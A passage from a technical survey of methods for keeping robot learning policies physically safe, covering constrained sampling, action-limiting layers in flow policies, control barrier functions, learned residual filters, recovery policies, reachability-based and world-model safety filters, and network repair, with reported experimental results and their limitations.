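With k = 10, a projection distance of δ = 10 gives half action and half noise, so the policy can still switch to a different route around the obstacle. A distance of 0.1 gives 99% action and 1% noise, so the next draw stays close. If denoising were exact, the next draw would follow the policy's distribution multiplied by a bell-shaped window of width δ/k near the projected action. This explains why the draws tend to be safer while remaining typical of the policy, but Bhattacharya and colleagues don't prove that the loop converges.

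A very small k approaches repeated redrawing from scratch, and a very large k approaches plain projection. On the shelf task, safe success was 71% with k = 5, 80% with k = 20 and 69% with k = 100. At the setting that produced the reported 81%, the first restart contained only about 0.6% noise, so most of the gain over projection on this task probably came from making the projected motion more natural rather than from switching routes. In the navigation task, the first restarts contained 19% to 37% noise, which makes switching routes much easier.

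Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested CS-Pi on a real Franka arm that had to place an apple on a plate without touching nearby objects. They used π0.5 without further training. CS-Pi completed 11 of 20 trials safely, compared with 8 for projection, 5 for guidance and 2 for the uncorrected policy. The advantage over the uncorrected policy is clear, but the three-trial lead over projection could be chance. CS-Pi took 0.143 seconds per step, about twice as long as the policy alone.

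If the loop runs out of attempts, CS-Pi projects its last draw and executes the result. This should make every action safe, as long as a safe action exists and the projection is exact. On the real arm, 4.8% of chunks needed this final projection, which typically left the motion 9.7 mm inside a forbidden region. The regions were boxes around the obstacles, so entering one didn't always mean contact, but the guarantee did not hold in practice. The system also estimated the boxes only once per trial, so it couldn't respond to an obstacle that moved.

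### ActSafeGuard: a constraint inside fine-tuning

PACT trains a policy on a constraint but can't enforce it, while CS-Pi enforces a constraint the policy never learned. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin et al., 2026) tries to do both for flow policies. It adds a layer that limits each generation step, and uses the same layer during fine-tuning and at run time.

The layer needs limits written as linear inequalities, such as a maximum angle or speed for each joint. Generation starts from noise inside these limits. At each step, the layer calculates the factor α that would scale the proposed step to just reach the nearest limit. If α is at least 1, the layer leaves the step unchanged, and otherwise it multiplies the step by α. No step crosses a limit, so the finished action stays within all of them.

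Suppose one joint is 0.1 radians from its limit, and the network proposes moving it by 0.2 and a second joint by 0.1. The layer halves the whole step, to 0.1 and 0.05. Proposing 0.4 and 0.2 would give the same result, but proposing 0.2 and 0.2 would give 0.1 and 0.1. The network can therefore change where it meets the limit, but it gains nothing from a longer step in the same direction. The layer's derivative carries this information into training:

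$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial d}=\alpha\left(I-\frac{d\,n^{\top}}{n^{\top}d}\right)$$

Here d is the proposed step, Δ is the shortened step, I is the identity matrix, and n is the direction pointing straight out through the limit. The derivative is zero for changes to d that only lengthen the step, and it keeps changes that slide the step along the limit.

#### Results on joint limits

Ma and colleagues tested the layer on four RoboTwin tasks with π0.5 and Fast-WAM, a policy also trained to predict video. They set the position and speed limits mostly to the extremes of the demonstrations, so no demonstration broke them. After ordinary fine-tuning on those demonstrations, π0.5 still stayed within the limits on only 48% of steps, and Fast-WAM on 20%. Many of the violations may have been tiny, because any movement beyond the demonstrated range counted. But the result shows that training on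 safe demonstrations alone doesn't make a policy stay within strict limits.

Policies trained with the layer obeyed the limits at every step. Average success rose from 75% to 82% with π0.5 and stayed at 83% with Fast-WAM. Clipping the finished actions of the ordinary policies also kept every step within the limits, but average success was about five percentage points lower than with the layer for π0.5 (77%) and about one point lower for Fast-WAM (82%).

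"Safe" in these tests means only that the joints stayed within their position and speed limits. An arm can do that and still knock over a cup. Ma and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real robot. In one, the arm had to guide a ball along an L-shaped track, and the layer kept the gripper inside the permitted corridor. The robot completed all ten trials with the layer and nine of ten without it, a difference too small to mean much.

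#### Does the policy have to learn about the constraint?

To find out, Ma and colleagues kept the layer but treated α as a constant when computing the training signal, an operation called stop-gradient. The layer still enforced the limits, but the network no longer learned how its proposals affected α. Success fell from 98% to 3% on a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits, and from 97% to 95% on a cup-placing task with only position limits. Since the tasks and the limits both differed, it isn't clear which caused the gap.

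On the same shoe task, clipping the actions of a policy that had never trained with the layer gave 90% success, so the collapse doesn't show that a policy must learn about its constraints. The failure came from training through the layer with a misleading signal. One plausible reason is that when the layer shortens a step, the network learns to propose longer movements to compensate, and the layer then has to shorten them even more.

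### When the constraint only answers yes or no

Joint limits are easy to write as inequalities. The set of arm postures that avoid a bottle is hard to write this way, but a collision checker can still test whether a particular posture is safe. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the layer to constraints defined by such a checker.

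To find α, the method checks several points along the proposed step. If one is unsafe, it repeatedly halves the interval between that point and the last safe one. Five halvings locate the boundary to within about 3% of the original interval. The training signal also requires the direction n. To estimate it, the method checks pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary. Each pair with one safe and one unsafe point gives a rough direction toward the unsafe region, and the method averages these directions.

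Ma and colleagues tested this on one simulated task, in which an arm moves a bottle past another bottle. The results below are from 30 episodes per version.

| Version of π0.5 | Successful episodes | Safe steps | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13 | 78% | 0.07 s |
| Safeguard with stop-gradient | 8 | 100% | 1.81 s |
| Full safeguard | 11 | 100% | 1.35 s |

Every step was safe with either version of the safeguard, and the difference between 8 and 11 successes could easily be due to chance. The stop-gradient test is therefore much less conclusive here than on the shoe task. Even with the full safeguard, the arm failed in 19 of 30 episodes, so keeping every step safe did not make it useful.

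The safeguard took about 19 times as long per chunk as the ordinary policy. Its collision checker used exact object positions from the simulator, in training and at run time. A real robot would have to estimate these positions from its cameras, and the checker would be only as reliable as those estimates. The checker also tests separate postures, so it doesn't guarantee that the movement between them is free of collisions.

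### Guarantees and information at deployment

The methods differ most in what they promise about a single action and in what the robot has to know when it acts.

| Method | Retrains the policy | Guarantee for each action | Needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | Yes | None | The usual observations |
| Gradient guidance | No | None | A differentiable cost and object positions |
| CS-Pi | No | Safe if the final projection is exact | A description of the safe actions and a way to find the nearest one |
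| ActSafeGuard | Yes | Within the stated limits | The limits as inequalities and the current joint positions |
| Binary-oracle method | Yes | Each posture passes the checker | A collision checker and object positions |

The strongest result, ActSafeGuard's 100%, is for the constraint that is easiest to specify, because a robot can always measure its own joint angles. Every method that enforces a constraint on obstacles depends on sensing them correctly. PACT doesn't need to sense them, but it can't adapt to a new kind of constraint without further training. If an engineer doesn't learn until the day of use that the arm must avoid a particular glass, CS-Pi is more suitable, provided the cameras can locate the glass.

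## Correcting actions while the original policy runs unchanged

CS-Pi and gradient guidance don't change a policy's weights, but they need access to the steps that turn noise into an action. A safety filter works on the finished action, so it can run alongside any policy, even one whose internals the engineer can't inspect. Some filters edit the action slightly, while others hand control to a separate policy until the danger has passed.

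### The safety layer

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues add a layer after the policy that predicts how each action will change a cost. The cost has to vary gradually, for example with the distance to a wall. The layer treats the next cost as a linear function of the action:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

A network learns the sensitivity g(s) from recorded steps. If the predicted cost is above the limit c̄, the layer replaces the proposed action a with the nearest action that meets the limit. This action has a closed form:

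$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-\bar c}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big)$$

Here λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes a new value for each action instead of adjusting it during training.

Suppose the policy proposes an action of 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.5, the current cost is 0.3 and the limit is 0.5. The predicted next cost is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so λ is (0.7 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.8. The corrected action is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the predicted cost to the limit of 0.5. The layer would leave any proposal of 0.4 or less unchanged.

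The correction takes only a few multiplications, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of g(s). If the network estimated the sensitivity as 0.4 when it was 0.5, the layer would choose an action of 0.5, and the next cost would be 0.55. The formula also handles only one limit at a time. When several apply, the layer corrects for the one with the largest multiplier, so moving away from one obstacle can push the robot towards another.

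A more basic weakness is that the layer checks only one step ahead. For example, a cart moving 0.5 m per step towards a wall 0.9 m away would still be 0.4 m from the wall after another step at full speed, so the layer allows that step. But if braking can reduce the cart's speed by only 0.1 m per step at each step, the cart would travel another 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0 m even if it braked fully now, so the collision is already unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues partly blamed this one-step limit for the layer's weak results on the cube task.

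### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter looks for the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\dot h(x)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Let h be the gap between a gripper and an obstacle, and let α(h) = 10h, in units of one per second. With a gap of 10 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m per second. At 1 cm it may approach at only 10 cm per second. The gap can keep shrinking but never reaches zero.

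With a single obstacle, finding the nearest permitted action is the same calculation as in the safety layer. The guarantee depends on choosing h so that some available action always satisfies the condition. This is easy for a slow gripper that can stop almost at once. For the cart, h has to include the stopping distance, so that h is already below zero when the cart is 0.9 m from the wall.

Such functions are hard to design by hand for complicated robots. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), learned filters succeeded in more than 90% of runs under their training conditions, compared with 58.5% for a hand-tuned barrier.

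#### A barrier for a vision-language-action model

A barrier function also needs the positions of objects, while a VLA model works from camera images. It has to leave out the objects that the robot is supposed to touch, or the filter will stop the arm from grasping its target. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, address both problems with a system called AEGIS, which runs behind an unchanged π0.5 model:

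1. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and names the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector locates the obstacle in the image, and depth measurements give a cloud of points on its surface.
3. The system fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around these points and places another around the gripper.
4. The gap between the ellipsoids serves as h, and a solver finds the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition.

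The last calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated household tasks with an added obstacle either near the target or in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 episodes with the filter controlling only the gripper's position, then repeated them with the filter also controlling the gripper's rotation.

| Movements controlled | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
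|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 19% | 78% | 51% | 68% |
| Position and rotation | 17% | 69% | 58% | 68% |

Filtering raised the success rate because the unfiltered arm often knocked an obstacle into a position where it hid or blocked the target. That rate includes episodes with collisions, so it doesn't measure how often the arm succeeded safely.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. With rotation included, collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes. They attribute these to misidentified obstacles, errors in locating them, and underestimates of their size. To remove stray measurements, the system discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud, which may leave part of an obstacle outside the ellipsoid. The barrier protects only the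 gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

On the longest tasks, with rotation included, success fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observe that an avoidance movement can move the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, for example higher above the table. The model may then behave erratically and fail to return to the task, and the filter cannot complete the task itself.

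### Learned edits

A barrier function requires an explicit description of the danger. That is feasible for the gap between two objects, but much harder for the friction and finger contacts that determine whether a robot hand drops a glass. A neural network can instead learn how to correct the original policy's actions.

SEditor, which Yu, Xu and Zhang introduced in 2022, trains two networks together. One proposes actions to maximize reward, and the other edits them to reduce future constraint violations. Training penalizes each edit by how much it lowers the predicted reward, so the editor can make large changes that don't hurt task performance. SEditor doesn't correct a fixed policy, because the proposing network also keeps learning.

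ResSafe, which Qu and colleagues developed for humanoid robots in 2026, does keep the policy fixed. It trains a second network to add a correction, called a residual, to each action. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, adapted it to a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand has to move an object to one position and orientation after another without dropping it. The residual network receives the state, the proposed action and a correction weight w, but not the goal. For each step that the object stays in the hand, it earns

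$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,\|\delta\|^2/16},$$

where δ is the correction. Dropping the object ends the episode and all further reward.

With w = 0.5, a typical correction of 10% of the action limit per joint lowers the reward for a step from 1 to about 0.995. Ignoring discounting, ten seconds (200 steps) of such corrections reduce the total reward about as much as dropping the object one step sooner. Small, continual corrections therefore increase the total reward if they delay a drop even slightly, while large ones must prevent a greater loss of reward.

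The original ResSafe subtracts a penalty from a reward of 1 per step, so a large correction can make the reward negative. A network can then earn more reward by dropping the object quickly than by holding it. Qu and colleagues prevented this with a large penalty for failure, whereas the reward in the formula is always positive.

During training, Chuang and colleagues drew w at random between 0 and 2 and gave it to the network as an input, so an operator can choose how strongly the filter intervenes without retraining it. At w = 0 corrections carry no penalty, and larger values keep the hand closer to the original policy. Like the dual-agent method, the filter balances safety against deviation from the original policy, but w does not limit the number of drops. Training the filter took about 4 hours per object, compared with 28 to 42 hours for the task policy.

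#### Results on a real hand

Chuang and colleagues tested the filter on a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass. The hand attempted 4,800 goals with the wrist in six orientations, and had ten seconds for each goal. They tested two task policies, one that received the object's position from a motion-capture system and one that used only a depth camera on the wrist. Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and about 23 degrees of it.

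| Policy | Filter (w = 0.5) | Goals reached | Drops | Mean time to first drop or end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 95.2% | 16 | 334 s |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5% | 4 | 465 s |
| Wrist camera | No | 71.8% | 88 | 228 s |
| Wrist camera | Yes | 66.7% | 46 | 354 s |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops but the hand missed 44 more goals, 29 of them with the rubber duck. With the camera, it prevented 42 drops and the hand missed 62 more goals. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the object, since a missed goal wastes ten seconds but a drop would destroy a wineglass.

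The wineglass was also the filter's main failure. With the camera, the hand dropped it 51 times without the filter and 40 times with it, while drops of the other three objects decreased from 37 to 6. The policy's estimate of the wineglass's position had occasional large errors that didn't appear in simulation, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that these explain the poor results.

The original policy in this study had already been trained with a penalty for drops. Its remaining drops were hard to foresee, because a seemingly stable object could slip after a barely visible finger movement and difficult goals were not especially dangerous. On goals largely outside the training range, the hand dropped only the wineglass, twice with the filter and twice without it, but it reached fewer goals with the filter.

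The filter helped more when the arm swung the hand about while the hand rotated an object. The hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it. In three lightbulb trials, though, the filter kept the bulb secure but stopped it from turning.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Editing an action helps if a safe action lies close to the proposed one. When a robot arm has jammed a plug against the edge of a socket, a slightly different push may not help, and the arm has to back away. A recovery policy is a separate policy for movements like this.

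Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, decides between the two policies with a safety critic's estimate of future risk. The robot executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The task policy resumes as soon as the estimated risk of its proposed actions falls below the threshold ε again. The rule fails if the critic underestimates the risk of a dangerous action, which is most likely in situations missing from its training data.

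Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add a second reason to take over, which is that the critic has too little evidence. Their critic outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, ν, α and β, that give its uncertainty as

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number ν represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. If α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 when ν is 5 and 1.0 when ν is 0.5. With the uncertainty threshold of 0.45 that Shithil and Liu used for their real robot, the recovery policy would take over in the low-evidence case no matter how small the predicted risk was.

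They trained the recovery policy on recordings of a person steering the robot out of near-failures. Then they let a Franka arm learn to insert a USB connector over three sessions of three hours per method. The table gives the final success rate and the average number per session of unsafe events, such as excessive force or contact with the motherboard.

| Method | Success | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
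| No filter | 71% | 56 |
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

All three filters used the same recovery policy, so the improvement from 32 events to 15 came from the uncertainty test. The gains were smaller in two simulated tasks, where SEVI had 30% and 13% fewer unsafe events than the ordinary critic. SEVI also does not guarantee safety. When Shithil and Liu changed the cable layout and added unfamiliar objects, the critic recognised only 57% of unsafe attempts, although it passed 91% of safe ones.

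The task policy kept learning throughout these sessions, and the unsafe events include its early mistakes. The figures therefore show that the switching rule works, but not how much safer it would make a frozen policy.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of carrying on with a particular policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, determines whether any sequence of actions can still avoid failure. Let l(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, that is negative in a failure. The value of a state is

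$$V(x)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ l(x_t).$$

For each policy, the inner part finds the smallest margin on the robot's future path. The outer part chooses the policy for which this smallest margin is largest. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, and the safety layer lacks this information. For the cart 0.9 m from the wall, the margin l is 0.9 but V is −0.1, because even with the best braking the cart would stop 0.1 m too far.

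The value satisfies an equation much like the one for a safety critic:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_a V(x')\Big\}$$

The classical method solves this equation on a grid of states. With 100 values for each quantity, a system with four quantities needs 100 million grid points. A hand with 16 joint angles and 16 joint speeds would need 10⁶⁴, so researchers approximate V with a neural network. This makes the method practical, but it no longer has a formal guarantee.

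The simplest filter based on V executes the policy's action until the value of the next state falls to a threshold, and then switches to the safest action. Oh, Lidard and colleagues, in *Safety with Agency*, propose a smoother version for racing cars that a human and a computer steer together. In its general form, it scores actions with a critic Q and requires

$$Q(x,a)\ \ge\ \beta\,Q(x,a_{\text{safe}}),$$

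where a_safe is the safest action and β is below 1. If the safest action scores 0.10 and β is 0.9, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that scores at least 0.09. Raising β makes the filter intervene earlier.

Chuang and colleagues compared the residual filter with both designs on the rubber duck in simulation, using about 51,000 goals per filter. The table includes two of the settings they tried for the smooth filter.

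| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Residual filter, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Smooth reachability filter, more permissive | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Smooth reachability filter, stricter | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Abrupt switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the reachability filters did worse because they have to predict when an action is dangerous, and drops are hard to predict. The residual filter corrects every action a little and doesn't need to identify the dangerous ones.

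The comparison probably makes the residual filter look better than it is, because Chuang and colleagues trained it three times for each object and deployed the best version. In a separate test on the duck, the residual filter reached an average of 80.4% of goals over three training runs, no better than the stricter reachability filter. The results for one object in simulation are also weak evidence about collision avoidance, where danger usually builds up more gradually.

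### Filters inside a learned world model

To apply reachability to camera images, researchers use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change after an action. They train a classifier on recorded failures to compute the margin l, and they learn V by reinforcement learning in futures the world model predicts. This latent safety filter can cover dangers that are hard to describe geometrically, but it relies on the world model to predict the future correctly and on the latent to contain the information that matters for safety.

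#### Wrong predictions and late interventions

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The latent filters they tested didn't react strongly enough to the change, and the car hit an obstacle.

Two of these filters already had safeguards against model errors. One becomes more cautious when several predictions disagree, but in the slippery zone the predictions agreed and were all wrong. The other compares the value function with its own training target, which came from the same faulty model.

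After each step, the filter that Cao and Bansal propose measures the distance between the latent that the model predicted and the latent inferred from the new camera image. Recent prediction errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of V within that radius. If V is 0.3 at the predicted point but −0.1 somewhere inside the radius, the filter intervenes. In the slippery zone, the growing errors caused the filter to turn the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also report fewer failures in tests on a real robot.

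The method provably limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, which is weaker than a limit on collisions. It also detects errors only after they occur. The filter starts with its largest permitted radius to compensate for the lack of initial data.

#### Refusing safe actions

A filter can always miss fewer unsafe actions by refusing more actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show that the latent determines how many safe actions the filter must then refuse. They group similar pairs of latent and action into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one that leads to a collision, a filter that makes one decision per cell can prevent the collision only by refusing all ten. They call the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells the overlap, and prove that such a filter must refuse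 at least this share to catch every unsafe action in the data.

Mootz and colleagues tested this on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. The camera image shows a block at a random position, and the filter brakes the ball whenever it rejects an action. They tested three filters, which differed in where the safety labels entered training, and set each one to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

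| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 0% |
| Classifier on the world model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 61% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 22% |

(The goals and stopped episodes are shares of the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable. In that test the separate encoder used a slightly more cautious classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

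The actual filters refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap implies because their classifiers can distinguish cases within a cell, but the ranking is still informative. Although the block was visible in the image, the world model's latent had discarded it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter on this latent never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. It refused almost a third of safe actions and accepted 15% of the actions for which the block was the danger.

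With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of all episodes that ended in contact with a wall or the block fell from 48% to about 7%. A filter that receives the right information can therefore reduce contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. The two more conservative filters allowed fewer wall contacts than this one. All these results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies only to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner that regularly heads for a particular gap might propose a different mixture.

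### Repeated takeovers

Blocking a dangerous action doesn't give the robot a better plan. Suppose a filter stops the arm in the cube task just before it hits the red cube. The frozen policy receives almost the same observation as before and outputs the same push, which the filter blocks again, and this repeats until the 50 steps are over. A recovery policy that pulls the arm back by 5 cm changes little, because the frozen policy then drives the arm forward along the same path. The robot avoids a collision but never gets the green cube to its destination.

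*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports this kind of failure with a simulated quadrotor, which stayed safe but ran out of time when its original controller performed poorly. The filter has no model of the task, so progress depends on the controller. Shithil and Liu also observed repeated switching between the task policy and the recovery policy early in training. The switching became rarer as the task policy improved, but a frozen policy cannot improve.

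An engineer can reduce stalling by choosing a recovery policy that moves around the obstacle instead of straight back, or by leaving it in control for longer. Either change makes the recovery policy responsible for part of the task. If the baseline policy is unsafe in most situations, the recovery policy performs most of the task and the robot uses little of the original skill.

### Training with the filter in place

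Stalling happens because a frozen policy has no information about the filter. A policy that trains with the filter running can learn from each intervention. If the filter always blocks pushes towards the red cube and the robot makes no progress, reinforcement learning will favour a different path. Dalal and colleagues recorded this effect in a simulated spaceship flying through a corridor. The safety layer corrected the ship's actions often at first and less often later, as the policy itself learned to avoid the walls.

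*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during training and deployment in a competitive touchdown game. The filter searches for an action that its safety critic accepts and that is as close as possible to the proposed one. If it finds none, it uses a separate fallback policy. Since unnecessary interventions put a player at a disadvantage, the task policy learns strategies that rarely trigger them. Changing the filter after training would remove this benefit, because the policy would have adapted to interventions that no longer occur.

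*CBF-RL* (2025) cautions that a policy trained behind a filter may never learn the constraint and so still need the filter at deployment. *CBF-RL* therefore filters actions during training and also rewards the policy for proposing safe actions, aiming for a policy that can run without the filter.

Both approaches need the task's reward and further practice, and they change the original policy. Another option is to train the policy to copy the filter's corrections. The residual filter for the robot hand instead adapts to the policy, training on its actions while the policy stays frozen. The filter can therefore learn which of the policy's recurring actions lead to drops, but it needs retraining for every new policy and object.

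The filter's training also covers only the situations in which the policy practised. When Chuang and colleagues used the hand on an arm for longer tasks, including picking objects up from a table, the filter made the results worse. The hand turned a rubber duck upright in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it, and screwed in a lightbulb in 4 of 5 trials without it and 3 of 5 with it. There were few trials and the causes are uncertain, but neither the policy nor the filter had trained on picking objects up or on a bulb held by a screw thread.

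## Repairing the network and removing unsafe behaviour from it

Repair changes the network so that the policy stops making a mistake, whereas a safety filter has to correct the mistake every time the policy makes it. The engineer starts with a trained network and a set of inputs, either a list or a whole region, for which its output is unsafe. The goal is a small change to the weights that makes those outputs safe and leaves the others unchanged. Repair has to make the output safe for every input in the set, while fine-tuning under a cost limit controls only the average cost.

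Small changes to a network's weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero until their input exceeds a threshold. Suppose one unit computes max(0, wx − 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 50. When x = 1, raising w from 1 to 1.02 switches the unit on and moves the output from 0 to 1, but when x = 0.5, the output stays at 0.

Changing a weight also changes the network's outputs for many inputs. If a network outputs an angle of 14 degrees for a robotic ankle where the limit is 10, lowering the constant term in its last layer by 4 removes the fault but also lowers every other angle by 4 degrees. Repair methods therefore need some way to preserve other outputs as well as weights.

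### Learning from a safety controller's takeovers

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a policy that already runs beside a safety controller. The controller uses a model of the robot to predict several steps ahead, and takes over if the policy's action would leave no safe way to continue. This keeps the robot safe if the model is right, but the prediction is slow. In the paper's driving test, the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The policy's network took 0.0003 seconds to produce one, and the safety controller took 0.39 seconds.

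The simplest repair uses the safety controller's takeovers as training data. The policy and the controller run together, and the policy is trained to reproduce the action the robot actually took in each state. This repeats until the controller no longer intervenes.

A policy that copies the takeovers perfectly may still do its task badly, because safety controllers are usually cautious. Zhou and colleagues assume that the original policy was the best possible for its task and that each step costs between 0 and 1. They prove that the takeovers add at most

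$$\varepsilon_1 H+\varepsilon_2(H-1)+\varepsilon_3\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

to the total cost of an episode of H steps, where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of takeovers in at least one, two and three states. With 100 steps, a 1% chance of three or more takeovers adds 49.5 to the bound, about half of the largest possible cost. The bound therefore permits a large loss even when repeated takeovers are rare.

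The full method is also designed to keep the repaired policy close to the original. It takes the safe trajectories from the simple repair and adjusts each one so that its actions are closer to what the original policy would do, without breaking the safety rule. It then trains the policy on the adjusted trajectories and repeats the process until the deviation stops shrinking. This is a form of the minimum-deviation problem. It requires the policy's weights and a model of how the robot moves, but not the task's reward or the original training data.

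Zhou and colleagues tested both repairs on a simulated car in a roundabout with a patch of ice. Under the original policy, the car held its speed of 8 m/s but skidded out of the lane and stayed out, violating the safety rule that it return within five seconds.

| Policy, with ice | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
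| Original with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Trained on takeovers | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Full method | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

Both repaired policies got back into the lane on the icy road without help. When the ice was gone, the policy trained on takeovers still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, while the one from the full method stayed in its lane. The simple repair had therefore made driving without ice worse.

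The evidence that a repaired policy is safe comes from sampled runs. In the driving test, each round of repair used ten runs. A policy that needed a takeover in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten runs without a takeover about 6% of the time.

### Distilling a filter into the policy

Training a policy to copy a safety filter's corrections is a form of distillation. The filter keeps the robot away from near-collisions, so recordings made with it contain few of the states in which its corrections matter most. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of robots that share a space. During training, a central filter based on control barrier functions corrects every unsafe action. The algorithm also generates synthetic states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other, uses the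 filter to compute a safe action for each, and trains the policy to imitate those actions. The finished policy runs without the filter.

In simulation with three robots and four obstacles, robots trained by a standard algorithm with the filter in place collided in 98% of episodes after the filter was removed. Adding the invented states reduced this to zero. With sixteen robots, the same algorithm led to collisions in every episode without the invented states and in 13% with them. The full method, which also learns the task only from actions that the filter has approved, led to collisions in 7%. In the settings used for training, its policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. Small quadrotors reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

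Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound. Let h be the distance between a robot and an obstacle beyond a required safety margin. The filter limits how fast h may shrink, and the policy may exceed that limit by some speed ν. If ν never exceeds ν̄, then

$$h\ \ge\ -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at all times, where α is a constant of the filter. With α = 2 per second and an excess of at most 0.1 m/s, the robot never gets more than 5 cm inside the margin, however long it runs. A margin of 10 cm would therefore prevent a collision.

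Training doesn't ensure that ν stays below a fixed value in every state, however. It reduces an average error over the states it samples. To get from there to a probability of collision, the proof makes three assumptions:

- The robots start outside the safety margins.
- They can change their velocity instantly.
- No group of states is more than C times as common in deployment as among the training samples.

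Under these assumptions, the probability of violating one constraint badly enough to collide at a given step is at most C × E[ν²]/(αρ)², where ρ is the margin. With C = 1, α = 2, a margin of 10 cm and a typical excess of 0.02 m/s, this bound is 1%. Over 100 steps it adds up to 100%, which rules nothing out, though the test results are much more encouraging. Most real robots control their acceleration, and for them an extra error term can use up most of the margin. Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements for these robots.

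Their policy was trained with the filter from the beginning, rather than derived from an existing unsafe policy. But the part of the proof that links the imitation error to ν holds for any controller whose actions the filter corrects. An engineer could therefore use an unsafe baseline policy as that controller and distil its corrected actions, though how well this would work is untested.

### NNRepLayer: solving for the weights of one layer

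Training on corrected actions makes the unsafe outputs less likely, but gradient descent gives no assurance that they are all gone. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, treat the safety rule as a hard condition and solve for the weights directly. Their method, NNRepLayer, chooses one layer and leaves the rest of the network alone:

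$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \sum_n\|y_n-t_n\|^2+\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Psi(x_n,y_n),\quad |\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}|\le\delta$$

Here θ denotes the layer's weights, y the network's output for sample n, t the recorded target for that sample, and δ the largest change to any weight. The safety rule Ψ must hold for each sample that needs repair. The sum keeps the outputs close to the training data, which limiting δ alone would not do.

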